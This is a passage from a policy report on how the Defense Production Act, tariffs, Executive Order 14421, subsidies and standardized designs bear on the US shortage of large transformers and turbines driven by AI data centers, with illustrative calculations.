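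The rating doesn't add drying ovens or test bays, so other customers lose the time that the utility gains. If a factory ships 50 transformers a year and has 125 in its queue, a new customer would normally wait two and a half years. If design and parts take a year, a rated order can jump ahead of 75 others and arrive a year and a half sooner. Each of those 75 orders then arrives about a week later, so their combined delay is also about a year and a half.

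*Illustration: rated orders at a factory with a two-and-a-half-year queue*

| Number of rated orders | Wait for the rated orders | Added wait for each order they pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 1 week |
| 10 | 1 to 1.2 years | 10 weeks |
| 50 | 1 to 2 years | 1 year |

Ratings also lose their value as more buyers get them. During the Second World War, American agencies issued so many high ratings that a high rating no longer guaranteed delivery. The government switched to allocating steel, copper and aluminum directly. Title I still allows this. An agency could, for example, tell the Butler Works to set aside part of its electrical steel for large transformers, which would leave less for makers of small ones.

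Foreign factories are a bigger obstacle. GAO, Congress's watchdog agency, describes Title I as a power over companies in the United States. Most of the country's power transformers are imported, and a factory in South Korea or Germany has no duty under American law to put a rated order first. The Defense Department has arrangements with several allies to prioritize its orders, but most are voluntary. American factories also depend on foreign parts, and may have to wait two years for bushings.

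Title I would have more effect on gas turbines. GE Vernova builds its large turbines in Greenville, South Carolina, and sells many of them abroad. Rated orders could move American buyers ahead of foreign ones, which would increase the US supply but not the world supply. Countries such as Vietnam that are already struggling to get turbines would wait longer, and foreign governments might respond by giving their own buyers priority for transformers.

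The government has used Title I for energy in emergencies. In 2001 it required gas suppliers to keep serving a California utility that was close to bankruptcy. In 2017 it gave priority to contracts for repairing Puerto Rico's grid after Hurricane Maria. In both cases a particular group of customers urgently needed supplies that existed elsewhere. A hospital or a small town that loses its only transformer fits that description better than an AI campus does. Because a supplier can't charge extra for a priority order, giving a small utility priority could also protect it from being outbid by a data center company.

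### Title III: paying for more production

Title III is the part of the Defense Production Act that can increase output. It allows loans, loan guarantees, subsidies, direct purchases and purchase commitments, which are promises to buy a product that a company has not made yet. A transformer manufacturer that received Title III money in early 2027 might spend it on another oven and test bay, which can take two to four years to arrive. The extra capacity would mainly help customers who order later, and a utility that already has a transformer on order would gain little at first.

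Title III support has to go to "domestic sources", which the Congressional Research Service defines as businesses in the United States or Canada and, in some circumstances, Australia or the United Kingdom. It can therefore support Hitachi Energy's American factories but not an expansion in South Korea, even if the Korean factory could deliver sooner.

Purchase commitments address manufacturers' fear that demand will collapse. In the earlier example, a $1 billion expansion earned $1.6 billion in a long boom and $400 million in a short boom, so on average it only covered its cost. Suppose the government promises to buy enough after a bust to keep the new capacity half busy for six years. If half the work brings half the profit, earnings in the short boom rise to $1 billion and the average to $1.3 billion. The board now has a reason to build, and the government pays nothing if the boom continues.

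A promise this large is still a serious risk for the government. If the manufacturer's profit is 20 percent of the sale price, the government would have to buy $500 million of equipment a year, or $3 billion over six years, to keep half of the new capacity in use. It could keep the equipment in reserve or resell it, but it would be reselling into a weak market.

This approach worked in the 1950s, when the government used Title III to help double American aluminum capacity and start a titanium industry. The government could sensibly buy much of that metal itself because it was building military aircraft. It has less use for hundreds of large transformers, since private companies own most of the grid.

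The case for purchase commitments also differs by type of equipment. Turbine makers already collect reservation fees and large advance payments, which give them some of the same assurance. Suppliers of bushings, castings and core steel may have weaker guarantees, and their projects are smaller. The whole expansion at Butler Works, for example, costs $200 million. A commitment to buy core steel would also help several transformer factories at once.

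### Title VII: letting competitors plan together

Companies that discuss production plans or prices with their competitors risk breaking antitrust law. According to The Conference Board, a business research group, Title VII of the Defense Production Act allows them to coordinate under government supervision. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose.

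The clearest energy example is nuclear fuel. In May 2025, Trump told the Energy Department to seek agreements with nuclear companies, and in August the department began setting up a consortium whose members can discuss joint purchases of enriched uranium and coordinate plans for every stage from mining to recycling. Enrichment companies hesitate to build centrifuges without buyers, and developers of advanced reactors struggle to raise money without a fuel supply. If several developers commit to buying together, their combined orders can justify an enrichment plant that no single order would support.

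The agreement produces no uranium by itself, and any enrichment plant that results from it will take years to build.

A similar agreement could let transformer makers share information about open production slots, which might help a buyer get an earlier slot at a factory it had not considered. It could also let utilities and manufacturers decide which substations should get scarce bushings first. But such an agreement would be risky for turbines, because regular meetings about capacity would make it easier for the three dominant manufacturers to keep supply tight.

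These agreements also take time to arrange. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that the president authorized one for munitions in June 2026, during the war with Iran. The defense official in charge said he had been working on it since around September.

### The determinations of 2022 and 2026

Presidents used the act often in its first three years and less often afterward, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*. Its use rose again during the COVID-19 pandemic. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the act since fiscal 2020, including $10 billion for the pandemic in a single law.

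In June 2022, President Biden signed a Title III determination on transformers and other grid components, along with four others on clean energy technologies. These formal findings allowed spending but provided no money. That August, the Inflation Reduction Act provided $500 million for use under the Defense Production Act. The Energy Department awarded about $230 million to makers of heat pumps and their parts. Transformer makers got little or nothing, and lead times for power transformers kept rising until 2024.

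Trump signed five more determinations on April 20, 2026. Akin Gump's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action* lists them as coal and baseload power (2026-08), large-scale energy infrastructure (2026-09), grid infrastructure (2026-10), petroleum (2026-11) and natural gas (2026-12). An executive order in March had already given Energy Secretary Chris Wright authority to offer Title III incentives.

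Determination 2026-10 matters most for power equipment. *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (Federal Register, 2026) calls the country's capacity to produce large-scale grid equipment "dangerously limited". It covers transformers, substations, high-voltage circuit breakers, protective relays, electrical core steel, and the raw materials and tools for making them. It attributes the shortage to limited domestic capacity, long waits, dependence on foreign suppliers and too little investment, which is a fair summary of the problem. Including tools and core steel allows the government to support the suppliers whose output limits transformer production.

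Gas turbines are not on the list in 2026-10. Support for them is more likely to come under 2026-09, because it covers the development, manufacturing and deployment of large-scale energy infrastructure.

All five determinations waive the requirements of section 303(a)(1) to (a)(6) of the act. Normally, the president must personally find in writing that a product is essential to national defense, that American industry can't reasonably be expected to supply it in time, and that Title III support is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical remedy. The government must also notify congressional committees of the shortfall and needs an act of Congress to spend more than $50 million on it.

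Trump made the three written findings in 2026-10 before waiving the requirement to make them. In practice, the waiver therefore mainly removes the steps involving Congress and the separate findings for each award. The law allows such a waiver during a national emergency, or when a shortage would severely impair national defense, and Trump had declared an energy emergency in January 2025. Presidents have used the waiver fairly regularly, including Biden in 2023.

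The waiver doesn't remove the need for building or environmental permits. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, Title III support is unlikely to do much to speed up large projects when permits, supply chains and construction also delay them. The determinations also provided no new money, so their effect depended on how the Energy Department used existing funds.

### Where the money went

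Congress put $1 billion into the act in July 2025, through the Republican budget law, and the money is available until September 30, 2027. Congress did not specify in the law what the money was for. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) explains that Republicans left out further directions because of budget rules, but that they and the White House had fossil fuel projects in mind.

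*Announced energy uses of the Defense Production Act in 2026*

| Use | Amount | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades at 13 coal-fired power plants | Up to $425 million | By June |
| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | Up to $75 million | By June |
| High-voltage connection in Alaska | Not stated | September |
| Transmission in Virginia and West Virginia | Up to $50 million | October |
| Constitution gas pipeline, Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million | October |
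| Gasoline and diesel production | $150 million | October |

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Alaska Railbelt Transmission Project* (2026) describes the Alaska project, and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* gives the fuel figure. The stated amounts total $742 million, two-thirds of it for coal. If all $742 million comes from the $1 billion, at most $258 million remains, minus whatever Alaska receives.

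The recipients are power companies and fuel projects, not equipment manufacturers. The Virginia and West Virginia project is the most directly related to the shortage, and it is expected to add about 290 MW of transmission capacity in two years. Appalachian Power, which will carry it out, expects $40 million to upgrade 14 miles of line near Lynchburg. The work could help customers waiting for grid capacity, but it makes the utility another buyer of conductors and other equipment. Upgrading the coal plants may also add to demand for parts.

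The choice of projects partly reflects what other money the department had available. Boudreau (2026), in *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid*, reports that the department turned to DPA money for transmission as a Biden-era infrastructure grant was running out.

A different Energy Department program targets the equipment shortage itself. On October 30 the department offered up to $237 million for grid supply chains, according to Legal 500's *DOE Opens $237 Million Funding Opportunity For Grid Equipment Supply Chains* (2026). It set aside $50 million for repairing and reusing retired equipment such as transformers, breakers and switchgear. The other $187 million is for American suppliers of alternative materials and parts, including electrical steel, ceramic bushings and copper windings. Recipients must pay at least half the cost of their projects.

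The department does not appear to be using the DPA for this program. It expects to make awards in September 2027. Repair projects can then last two years and manufacturing projects four, so some will run until 2031. Repair is faster because a refurbished transformer already has a core and a tank. T&D World's *DOE Launches $237M Grid SCALED Initiative to Boost Domestic Supply Chains* reports that Congress authorized up to $375 million for the wider program, which is less than the DPA money for coal plants.

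### Whether the law is still in force

The act's temporary powers were in force as of December 6, 2026, but they expire on December 11 unless Congress extends them. They had been due to end on September 30, but the stopgap budget law that Trump signed on September 2 changed the date in section 2004, according to the text in the Congressional Record (2026).

Congress has been extending the act for a few months at a time. The powers lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then extended them to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30. Another short extension is most likely, because lawmakers need a new stopgap budget by the same December deadline. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes a Republican senator who expects one lasting until February or March. The White House has suggested March 31. A stopgap budget would extend the DPA's powers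 only if it included a clause like the one in September.

A lapse would not cancel existing contracts. During the 2025 lapse, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to old ones, but they could arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already had a rating. New Title III awards would also be difficult, even with money left in the fund. The section that allows voluntary agreements is permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), so the nuclear fuel agreement could continue.

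Short extensions of the Act are a particular problem for purchase commitments. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a factory needs to be able to rely on a commitment for ten years, but the authority to make new ones may last only three months at a time. A signed contract should survive a lapse in that authority, but the manufacturer can't count on getting a second contract. Later presidents can also withdraw determinations, as Trump has done with some of Biden's.

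A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the temporary powers to September 2031. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but as of August the Senate had no matching bill. The House bill would end the president's power to waive the Title III requirements. It would also replace the rule that support above $50 million needs an act of Congress with a requirement to notify Congress of support above $100 million. Title I would apply only during a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. This would make little immediate difference to energy projects, because the energy emergency declared in January 2025 is a national emergency.

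### Criticism and defense of how the law is used

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to the law's broad use under both parties. Grabow argues in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that presidents now use a tool for wartime mobilization to intervene in the economy more generally. In his view, administrations stretch the meaning of national defense to subsidize industries they favor.

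The spending so far gives this criticism considerable support. Biden used the law for heat pumps and Trump has used it for a coal export terminal, and neither is an obvious military need. Roll Call also found that several October announcements took place in areas with competitive elections, with lawmakers or candidates from the president's party attending.

The administration argues that energy supply is a matter of national defense. Wright said in June that the coal investments would strengthen energy security and reinforce "strategic supply chains". The April determinations say much the same about the grid, and the law defines national defense to include energy production. SAFE, a group that campaigns for energy security, called the grid determination a "critical step" and cited waits of several years for large power transformers.

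There is also a practical argument for keeping the coal plants open. They already have turbines, step-up transformers and grid connections, so they can maintain electricity supply during the years it would take to replace them with new gas plants. This is a reasonable response to an electricity shortage in a region like PJM, but it does not help a data center campus that is waiting for a transformer. The export terminal does not help with the electricity shortage or the wait for transformers.

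Cato's objection is weaker for grid equipment than for most other uses of the law, because military bases depend on the civilian grid and only a few suppliers make some of its parts. Even so, the money may not go where it is needed. The April grid determination identified transformers and core steel, but the only grid awards reported by the end of October were for transmission lines.

### Orders that keep old power plants running

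In an emergency, the Energy Department can also use section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to order a power plant to run for up to 90 days at a time, and it can renew the order. This authority is permanent, so it doesn't depend on what Congress does in December.

In May 2025, the department ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan (about 1.4 GW) to stay open, days before it was due to close. It gave similar orders to two units at the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania and later to coal plants in other states, and has repeatedly renewed orders. Campbell's owner reported a net cost of $80 million by the end of September 2025, which electricity customers across the region have to cover.

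These orders preserve supply immediately and need no new transformer or turbine. The Campbell plant alone has more capacity than the Crane nuclear plant will bring back in 2027. But the orders only prevent a loss, and they can't cover more plants once there are no more retiring ones to keep open. Old plants also break down more often, and their owners may have put off maintenance because they expected to close them. A 90-day order gives owners little reason to pay for a major overhaul.

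The department also used section 202(c) during a winter storm in January 2026, when it allowed grid operators in Texas and the mid-Atlantic states to call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites. Running those generators for a few hours can free grid power for homes without new construction. If operators could count on the generators in every emergency, they might connect some new data centers sooner, although diesel exhaust and air permits limit how often the generators can run.

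## Domestic factories, tariffs and import restrictions

Emergency powers can keep an old power plant open or move an order up the queue, but making more equipment requires more factories. Imports make up about 80 percent of the US supply of large transformers. Manufacturers are now building factories in the United States, and the Trump administration is encouraging them with tariffs and restrictions on foreign equipment. The new factories will start to increase supply noticeably around 2028. The tariffs already raise costs, and the restrictions could lengthen waits before then.

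### Where imported transformers come from

South Korea, Mexico, Canada, Germany and Austria are among the largest suppliers of large transformers to the United States. The country relied on imports before the AI boom. In a 2022 review, the Energy Department estimated that American buyers purchased about 750 large power transformers in 2019, 82 percent of them imported.

Imports from China have grown quickly, though probably not in the largest sizes. Bloomberg reported that Wood Mackenzie counted more than 8,000 Chinese "high-power" transformers imported in 2025, up from fewer than 1,500 in 2022. Most of them can't be large power transformers, because the whole country would have needed only about 1,600 of those in 2025 if purchases had grown as fast as demand for all power transformers, by 116 percent.

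Wood Mackenzie's other figures also point to smaller units. Its estimated shortage of 7,373 power transformers was about 30 percent of demand, which implies demand for nearly 25,000 a year. Most of those must be well below 100 MVA. US import statistics list oil-filled transformers above 100 MVA separately, but the reported total evidently covers a much wider range of sizes. The Chinese figure is good evidence that American buyers have turned to China for small and medium-sized units, but it is little help in identifying who makes the 345 kV transformers at the edge of a gigawatt campus.

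### The new plants

*Announced US plants and expansions, with the companies' own costs and dates*

| Company and place | Product | Cost | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, Fort Worth, Texas | Switchgear for data centers | $190 million | Open |
| Siemens Energy, Charlotte, North Carolina | Large transformers | $150 million | Early 2027 |
| HD Hyundai Electric, Montgomery, Alabama | Large transformers | About $200 million | 2027 |
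| Eaton, Jonesville, South Carolina | Three-phase transformers | $340 million | 2027 |
| Hitachi Energy, South Boston, Virginia | Large transformers | $457 million | 2028 |
| Hyosung, Memphis, Tennessee | Large transformers, up to 765 kV | $157 million | 2028 |

ABB is also spending $120 million on low-voltage equipment plants in Tennessee and Mississippi. Companies tend to announce spending and jobs rather than the number of units they will produce, though Hyosung expects its Memphis expansion to raise capacity there by more than half.

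The best-known cancellation is Cleveland-Cliffs' transformer plant in West Virginia, but the Memphis factory is a more informative case. Mitsubishi Electric spent about $200 million on it and opened it in 2013, then struggled to get enough orders to fill it while demand was flat. Hyosung agreed to buy it in 2019 for less than $50 million.

Siemens Energy announced the Charlotte project in February 2024, and the first transformer will come out about three years later. Full output takes longer because a new winder may need a year or more of practice before working alone on a high-voltage coil, and early mistakes lead to failed tests that tie up the oven and the test bay. Utilities also want to audit a factory and see test results from its first units before approving it for large orders. A plant that opens in 2028 at a quarter of its planned output and adds another quarter each year would reach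 full output in 2031.

These plants could close roughly 40 to 80 percent of the deficit in large transformers. If demand is 1,620 units a year and supply falls 30 percent short, the gap is about 490 units. Four of the projects in the table make large transformers. A drying oven can handle about 50 large units a year, so one or two new ovens at each site would add 200 to 400 units a year.

*Illustration: effect of the four large-transformer projects at full output, with 2025 demand and imports unchanged*

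| | Today | One oven each | Two ovens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-made units a year | 227 | 427 | 627 |
| Imported units a year | 907 | 907 | 907 |
| Shortfall | 30% | 18% | 5% |
| US-made share of supply | 20% | 32% | 41% |

On these assumptions, the plants would close 40 to 80 percent of the gap, but not until around 2030. The number of ovens is a guess, and the 30 percent shortfall probably includes old orders. Demand could also keep growing. Even in the best case, the United States would import more than half of its large transformers, and the extra 400 units would need nearly 38,000 tons of core steel a year, much of it probably foreign.

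### How the tariffs work against each other

A tariff on electrical steel helps the only American mill that makes it but hurts the mill's customers. When the United States put a 25 percent tariff on steel in 2018, the tariff did not cover transformer cores or the cut sheets, called laminations, that go into them. A company could avoid the tariff by having the steel cut and stacked in Canada or Mexico. In S&P Global (2020), the mill's owner complained that importers were doing this and warned that its two plants could close.

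The Commerce Department opened an investigation into imported cores, laminations and transformers in May 2020. President Trump took no action on it before leaving office, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Releases Electrical Transformers Section 232 National Security Report* (2021).

The current tariffs cover every stage, at different rates. The April proclamation that set them, Federal Register's *Strengthening Actions Taken To Adjust Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper* (2026), applies each tariff to the full value of the product, not just the value of its metal. The product lists are in the White House's *Annex I-B* (2026) and *Annex III* (2026), as revised in June.

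*Main US metal tariffs on transformers and their materials, December 2026*

| Import | Rate |
|---|---|
| Electrical steel | 50% |
| Copper products | 50% for most, 25% for some |
| Laminations and finished cores | 25% |
| Oil-filled transformers up to 10 MVA | 25% |
| Oil-filled transformers above 10 MVA | 15%, rising to 25% on January 1, 2028 |
| Dry transformers above 0.5 MVA | 15%, rising to 25% on January 1, 2028 |
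| Most other transformer parts | 15%, rising to 25% on January 1, 2028 |

The 15 percent rates include the ordinary customs duty. Rates are often lower for British products, and the rate is 10 percent for products made with American metal. To qualify for the 10 percent rate, a product originally had to use only American metal, but the government has since lowered the threshold to 85 percent, according to NFFS's *Trump Administration Modifies Section 232 Tariffs*. The lower rate gives a core maker in Mexico a reason to buy steel from Pennsylvania. Importers generally pay an older 25 percent duty on Chinese electrical equipment as well. Some Canadian goods have faced extra duties since October 30, Newsroom America reports, but it is unclear whether transformers are among them.

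Moving core-making abroad can still save money. An American factory pays a 50% duty on imported core steel but only 25% on imported finished cores. Importing the finished core therefore incurs less duty as long as the core is worth less than twice as much as its steel.

The 94-ton core described earlier can serve as an example, assuming that the steel costs $3,000 a ton, the finished core $400,000 and the whole transformer $5 million.

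*Illustration: duty on one large transformer, depending on what crosses the border*

| Import | Value | Duty now | Duty from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core steel | $282,000 | $141,000 | $141,000 |
| Finished core | $400,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Whole transformer | $5 million | $750,000 | $1.25 million |

A factory that imports the core saves $41,000 in duty, and cutting and stacking may also be cheaper abroad. A note in the June list may reduce the duty on some imported cores further. It lowers the rate on parts that manufacturers import only to make certain "fixed industrial equipment", but it is not clear whether large transformers count.

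The duty on a whole transformer is much larger, so on balance the tariffs favor building large units in the United States. They do so by raising the price of imports, most of which American plants can't yet replace. Until they can, the tariff is mostly a tax on buyers. It also lets domestic manufacturers charge more.

Most buyers ordering large transformers now won't get the lower rate, because at the average wait their transformers will arrive in 2029, when the duty will be 25 percent. This hardly matters to an AI developer, which would pay $10 million in duty on eight transformers for a campus that costs tens of billions of dollars. A small utility replacing a failed unit would have to pay an extra $1.25 million, and would probably pass the cost on to its customers.

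In late November, the US Trade Representative proposed additional duties on 14 economies, including South Korea, Japan, the European Union and China. The rates would be up to 35 percent for economies other than China. The proposals would largely exempt steel products and derivatives already subject to the metal tariffs, but the notice for China has no such general exemption, according to SteelOrbis' *US excludes most steel products from proposed Section 301 tariffs* (2026). Hearings begin on January 25, 2027.

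### Executive Order 14421

On August 26, 2026, Trump declared a national emergency over foreign equipment in the bulk-power system (the transmission network and the power plants that keep it reliable). The order was originally numbered 14420, and some early summaries use that number. Several news reports described the order as a ban. For example, T&D World's *Trump Blocks Some Foreign-Made Grid Equipment in U.S. Citing 'National Emergency'* states that it prohibits any import or installation of foreign-produced equipment for the system.

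The order is narrower than that. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), bars a purchase, import, transfer or installation only if all of these conditions hold:

- The equipment is foreign-produced, meaning that nobody manufactured, produced or assembled it in the United States.
- The transaction began after August 26, 2026.
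- The energy secretary has determined that the equipment, or a critical component, software or service that goes with it, comes from a supplier tied to a "covered foreign entity".
- The secretary has also determined that the transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage, unauthorized access or supply disruption, or some other unacceptable risk to national security.

Covered foreign entities include countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Foley & Lardner's *Grid Security Redux*. The secretary can add others. South Korea, Mexico and Germany, which supply many of the large transformers, are not covered now. But suppliers under Chinese jurisdiction are covered, which could include a European or Japanese company's factory in China.

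The equipment list includes substation transformers, high-voltage breakers, protective relays, turbines and generators. Lines of 69 kV and above are covered, but local distribution is not. A 345 kV campus substation and an on-site power plant that supports the grid would therefore probably be covered, while the 480-volt transformers at the buildings probably would not. It is harder to predict whether a data center's backup equipment would be covered, because the list also includes uninterruptible power supplies "supporting critical infrastructure".

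Under the order's definition of "foreign-produced," a high-voltage breaker assembled in Mexico with a critical Chinese part could be barred, while the same breaker assembled in Texas appears not to be covered. The Energy Department has asked for comments on how to treat final assembly and foreign components, according to Steptoe's *DOE Seeks Comments On Foreign Power Equipment Restrictions Under Trump Executive Order* (2026).

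The order also lets the secretary require owners to monitor, isolate, replace or remove equipment that is already running, after considering reliability and whether secure replacements are available. Suppliers have ways to get approval, including licenses, agreed safeguards and a possible list of pre-qualified vendors.

The Department of Energy must publish its rules by December 24, 2026. It took public comments from September 9 to October 9, according to Mayer Brown's *Department Of Energy Issues Request For Information* (2026), but did not appear to have published any rules as of early December. Recommendations for changing federal purchasing to favor American-made energy equipment are due by February 22, 2027.

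The rules need to define when a transaction begins. National Law Review (2026) notes that it could be when the buyer signs a purchase order, when the equipment ships, or at some other time. These dates are a few weeks apart for most goods, but they can be years apart for a large transformer. Existing contracts give no protection, so if the shipment date counts, the restrictions could apply to a transformer that a utility bought in 2025.

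### Security against delay

The administration argues on security grounds that foreign equipment might give another country hidden remote access, and that a country could stop supplying equipment the United States can't make for itself.

Remote access is a more plausible danger for inverters, relays and control systems than for a transformer, which is mostly steel, copper and oil. A transformer does have electronic monitors and controls for its tap changer, and an attacker who gained access to them might cause damage. In 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that federal officials had sent a Chinese transformer, bought for a substation in Colorado, to a national laboratory for examination. The government has never published evidence of a backdoor in it, but it might keep such a finding secret.

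The supply argument is stronger. China already requires export licenses for yttrium, which turbine makers need, and it could do the same with transformers or their parts. But an import ban would cause the same loss of supply it is meant to guard against, and the loss would be certain and come sooner. A ban makes sense if it gives other suppliers time to expand before a crisis, which is an argument for phasing it in.

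Manufacturers and utilities have been polite about the order's aims but worry about its details. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association, whose members include American factories that could gain from less competition, supports the order but told Utility Dive that companies need much more clarity about who is covered. In Trabish (2026), *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*, industry representatives object to restrictions based on equipment's origin instead of its capabilities and warn that these could discourage investment. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects significant uncertainty for data center developers trying to move quickly.

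The delay would depend on how much supply buyers lose. Suppose customers face a wait of two and a half years and the order removes factories that make a tenth of the supply. If the remaining factories take over all of the orders, the wait rises by more than three months, to about 2.8 years. National Law Review warns that utilities, lenders and insurers may also avoid suppliers that the rules don't cover, out of caution. If that brings the lost supply to a fifth, the wait rises to about 3.1 years. The effect should be smaller for the largest transformers, as long as the secretary does not extend the rules to allied countries. South Korean manufacturers' shares rose after the announcement because investors expected them to replace Chinese suppliers.

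### Tax credits, loans and demand guarantees

Tariffs make equipment buyers pay for domestic production, while subsidies spread the cost among taxpayers. RMI and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, have proposed measures including tax credits, loans and demand guarantees. These measures differ mainly in what happens if the data center boom ends early.

In the earlier example of a $1 billion expansion, the factory earns $200 million a year on $1 billion of sales. A long boom gives it eight years of these earnings, or $1.6 billion in total, while a short one gives it two years, or $400 million.

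*Illustration: profit or loss on a $1 billion expansion, in millions of dollars*

| Support | Long boom | Short boom | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +600 | −600 | None |
| Tax credit for 30% of the investment | +900 | −300 | 300 in both cases |
| Tax credit for 10% of production costs | +1,240 | −440 | 640 or 160 |
| Loan at 3 points below the market rate | +765 | −435 | About 165 in both cases |
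| Guarantee to keep half the plant busy for six years after a bust | +600 | 0 | None, or 3,000 of purchases |

A production credit pays most when demand is strong, which is when the manufacturer least needs help. An investment credit helps whether demand is strong or weak, but it also goes to companies that would have built factories anyway, as several are now doing. Only the demand guarantee removes the manufacturer's loss if demand falls, though it could leave the government with $3 billion of equipment. Low-interest loans would help a small supplier of castings or insulators more than a large company that can already borrow easily.

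In a 2022 law, Congress offered a 30 percent investment credit to factories making grid equipment and other energy products, but the government had allocated the entire $10 billion by January 2025. The CIRCUIT Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would create a 10 percent production credit for distribution transformers, which are already less scarce, but would not cover large transformers.

Even a subsidized factory can't sell to utilities that leave it off their preferred-supplier lists. Changing how utilities approve suppliers costs far less than building a factory and could bring in existing foreign capacity sooner, as long as the rules due on December 24 don't exclude that capacity.

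## Standard designs and equipment reserves

New transformer factories will not add much supply until about 2028, but existing ones could probably ship more if customers ordered fewer different designs. Interchangeable transformers would also let utilities share spares and keep a smaller reserve. Small trials of both ideas have gone well, but nobody has published a measurement of how much faster a factory could deliver a standard range of transformers. A government that filled a reserve during the current shortage would also make other buyers wait longer.

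### Why large transformers are custom-made

A transformer has to match the voltages on both sides, and American utilities built their networks at different voltages. EPRI's *The Role of Recovery Transformers in an Integrated HILF Event Strategy* (2012) counts 1,547 US transformers with a high side of 345 kV or more. They come in 18 voltage combinations, four of which make up most of the total.

*Most common voltage pairs among these 1,547 transformers, calculated from EPRI's count*

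| Voltages (kV) | Transformers | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|
| 345 / 138 | 689 | 45% |
| 500 / 230 | 225 | 59% |
| 345 / 115 | 173 | 70% |
| 345 / 230 | 136 | 79% |

A small catalog of standard designs could therefore cover much of the high-voltage grid, but it might suit data centers less well. A campus that steps straight down from 345 kV to 34.5 kV needs a voltage combination that only four transformers in the count had, although the count dates from 2010.

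Impedance also varies, from 9 to 15 percent in most of these units. A short circuit just beyond a 250 MVA transformer with a 34.5 kV output could draw about 46,000 amperes at 9 percent impedance and about 28,000 at 15 percent. If the breakers in the substation can interrupt only 40,000 amperes, the utility needs the higher impedance. But high impedance makes the output voltage sag more under load, so utilities don't simply choose the highest figure.

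A spare with the wrong impedance also shares load badly. Transformers in parallel divide the load in inverse proportion to their impedances. If two 250 MVA units have impedances of 9 and 15 percent, the first carries 62.5 percent of the load. It reaches its limit when the pair carries 400 MVA, leaving 100 MVA of capacity unused.

A replacement transformer may also have to fit the site's old foundation, stand between existing firewalls and connect to the lines at the same points as the old bushings. Near houses it may have to be quieter, which usually requires a lower flux density in the core and more steel.

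Some of the variety comes from habit, as utility engineers reuse their own specifications, which already match their spare parts and relay settings. NIAC found that neither utilities nor manufacturers had enough incentive to standardize. Small units vary even more. By one estimate, there are more than 80,000 different distribution transformers.

### What a standard range would save

The manager of a federal transformer project told AFCEA, a military communications association, that designing a traditional large transformer can take six to nine months. A repeat order can reuse the drawings, so the same engineers could handle more orders. That is a larger benefit than faster delivery. Most orders today would arrive less than six months sooner, because engineers can do the design work while an order waits for a production slot.

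Standard designs shorten testing a little. Technicians must still run high-voltage tests on every large unit, but industry standards let a manufacturer skip the hours-long heat run if it has already tested a thermally identical one.

Factories also lose time when they switch designs. Suppose workers need a week to prepare tools and parts for each new design and four weeks to wind each transformer. Ten identical transformers then take 41 weeks instead of the 50 needed for ten different ones, so yearly output rises by 22 percent. A factory whose output is limited by its drying oven would gain nothing from using identical designs.

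Standard designs may help most with parts that manufacturers buy from suppliers. A manufacturer that knows it will build the same model all year can order bushings, which have a two-year wait, before it has customers for the transformers. It often can't order parts this early for custom units.

Published evidence on the total gain is limited. One large manufacturer told NIAC that more standardization could raise output at its existing plants "by a significant factor", but gave no number. According to *Strengthening America's Grid Supply Chain* (Jereza, 2026), the Energy Department plans to promote common configurations as part of its $375 million grid supply chain program. The department expects the whole program to cut lead times by up to 10 percent and utilities' spending on essential equipment by as much as 25 percent. Ten percent of the 128-week average is about 13 weeks. The $237 million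 already on offer is for other purposes, so the money for common configurations presumably has to come from the remaining $138 million.

### The recovery transformer and the flexible transformer

In the best-known trial, in March 2012, crews moved three single-phase transformers to a CenterPoint Energy substation outside Houston, installed them and switched them on in five and a half days. The Department of Homeland Security and EPRI ran the project, RecX, and ABB built the transformers. EPRI estimates that the same job takes four weeks with a conventional transformer. The DHS Science and Technology Directorate's *Recovery Transformer (RecX)* gives a figure of two months or more.

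Most of the time saved came from making the units easier to move. A conventional single-phase unit of this class weighs 225,000 to 250,000 pounds and usually travels by rail. EPRI required each RecX to weigh about 120,000 pounds including its trailer, so it could go by road. It also allowed 60 hours for installation, compared with about a week for a conventional unit.

One design can replace more than 90 percent of the country's 345/138 kV transformers, or at least 620 of them. The prototype was 99.78 percent efficient, compared with 99.8 percent for conventional units. A bank of the new transformers carrying 600 MW would lose 120 kW more than a conventional bank, worth about $53,000 a year at $50 per megawatt-hour.

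EPRI also required the RecX to cost 20 percent less than a conventional equivalent, but does not report what the units cost. The five and a half days don't include manufacturing, so a recovery transformer saves time only if somebody has already bought and stored it. EPRI proposed a second phase to plan wide deployment, but the proposal has not led to a national fleet.

A later trial tested a single transformer designed to work in more locations. The utility Cooperative Energy switched it on in Columbia, Mississippi, in September 2021. Its owner can choose among three output voltages (57.5, 69 and 80.5 kV) and adjust the impedance from 4.3 to 9.3 percent while it is running. *Design, Deployment, and Characterization of the World's First Flexible Large Power Transformer* (Ndiaye and Betancourt, 2022) describes the unit. Changing the impedance alters the fault current, so GE and its partner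 Prolec GE also built a protection system that updates its own settings.

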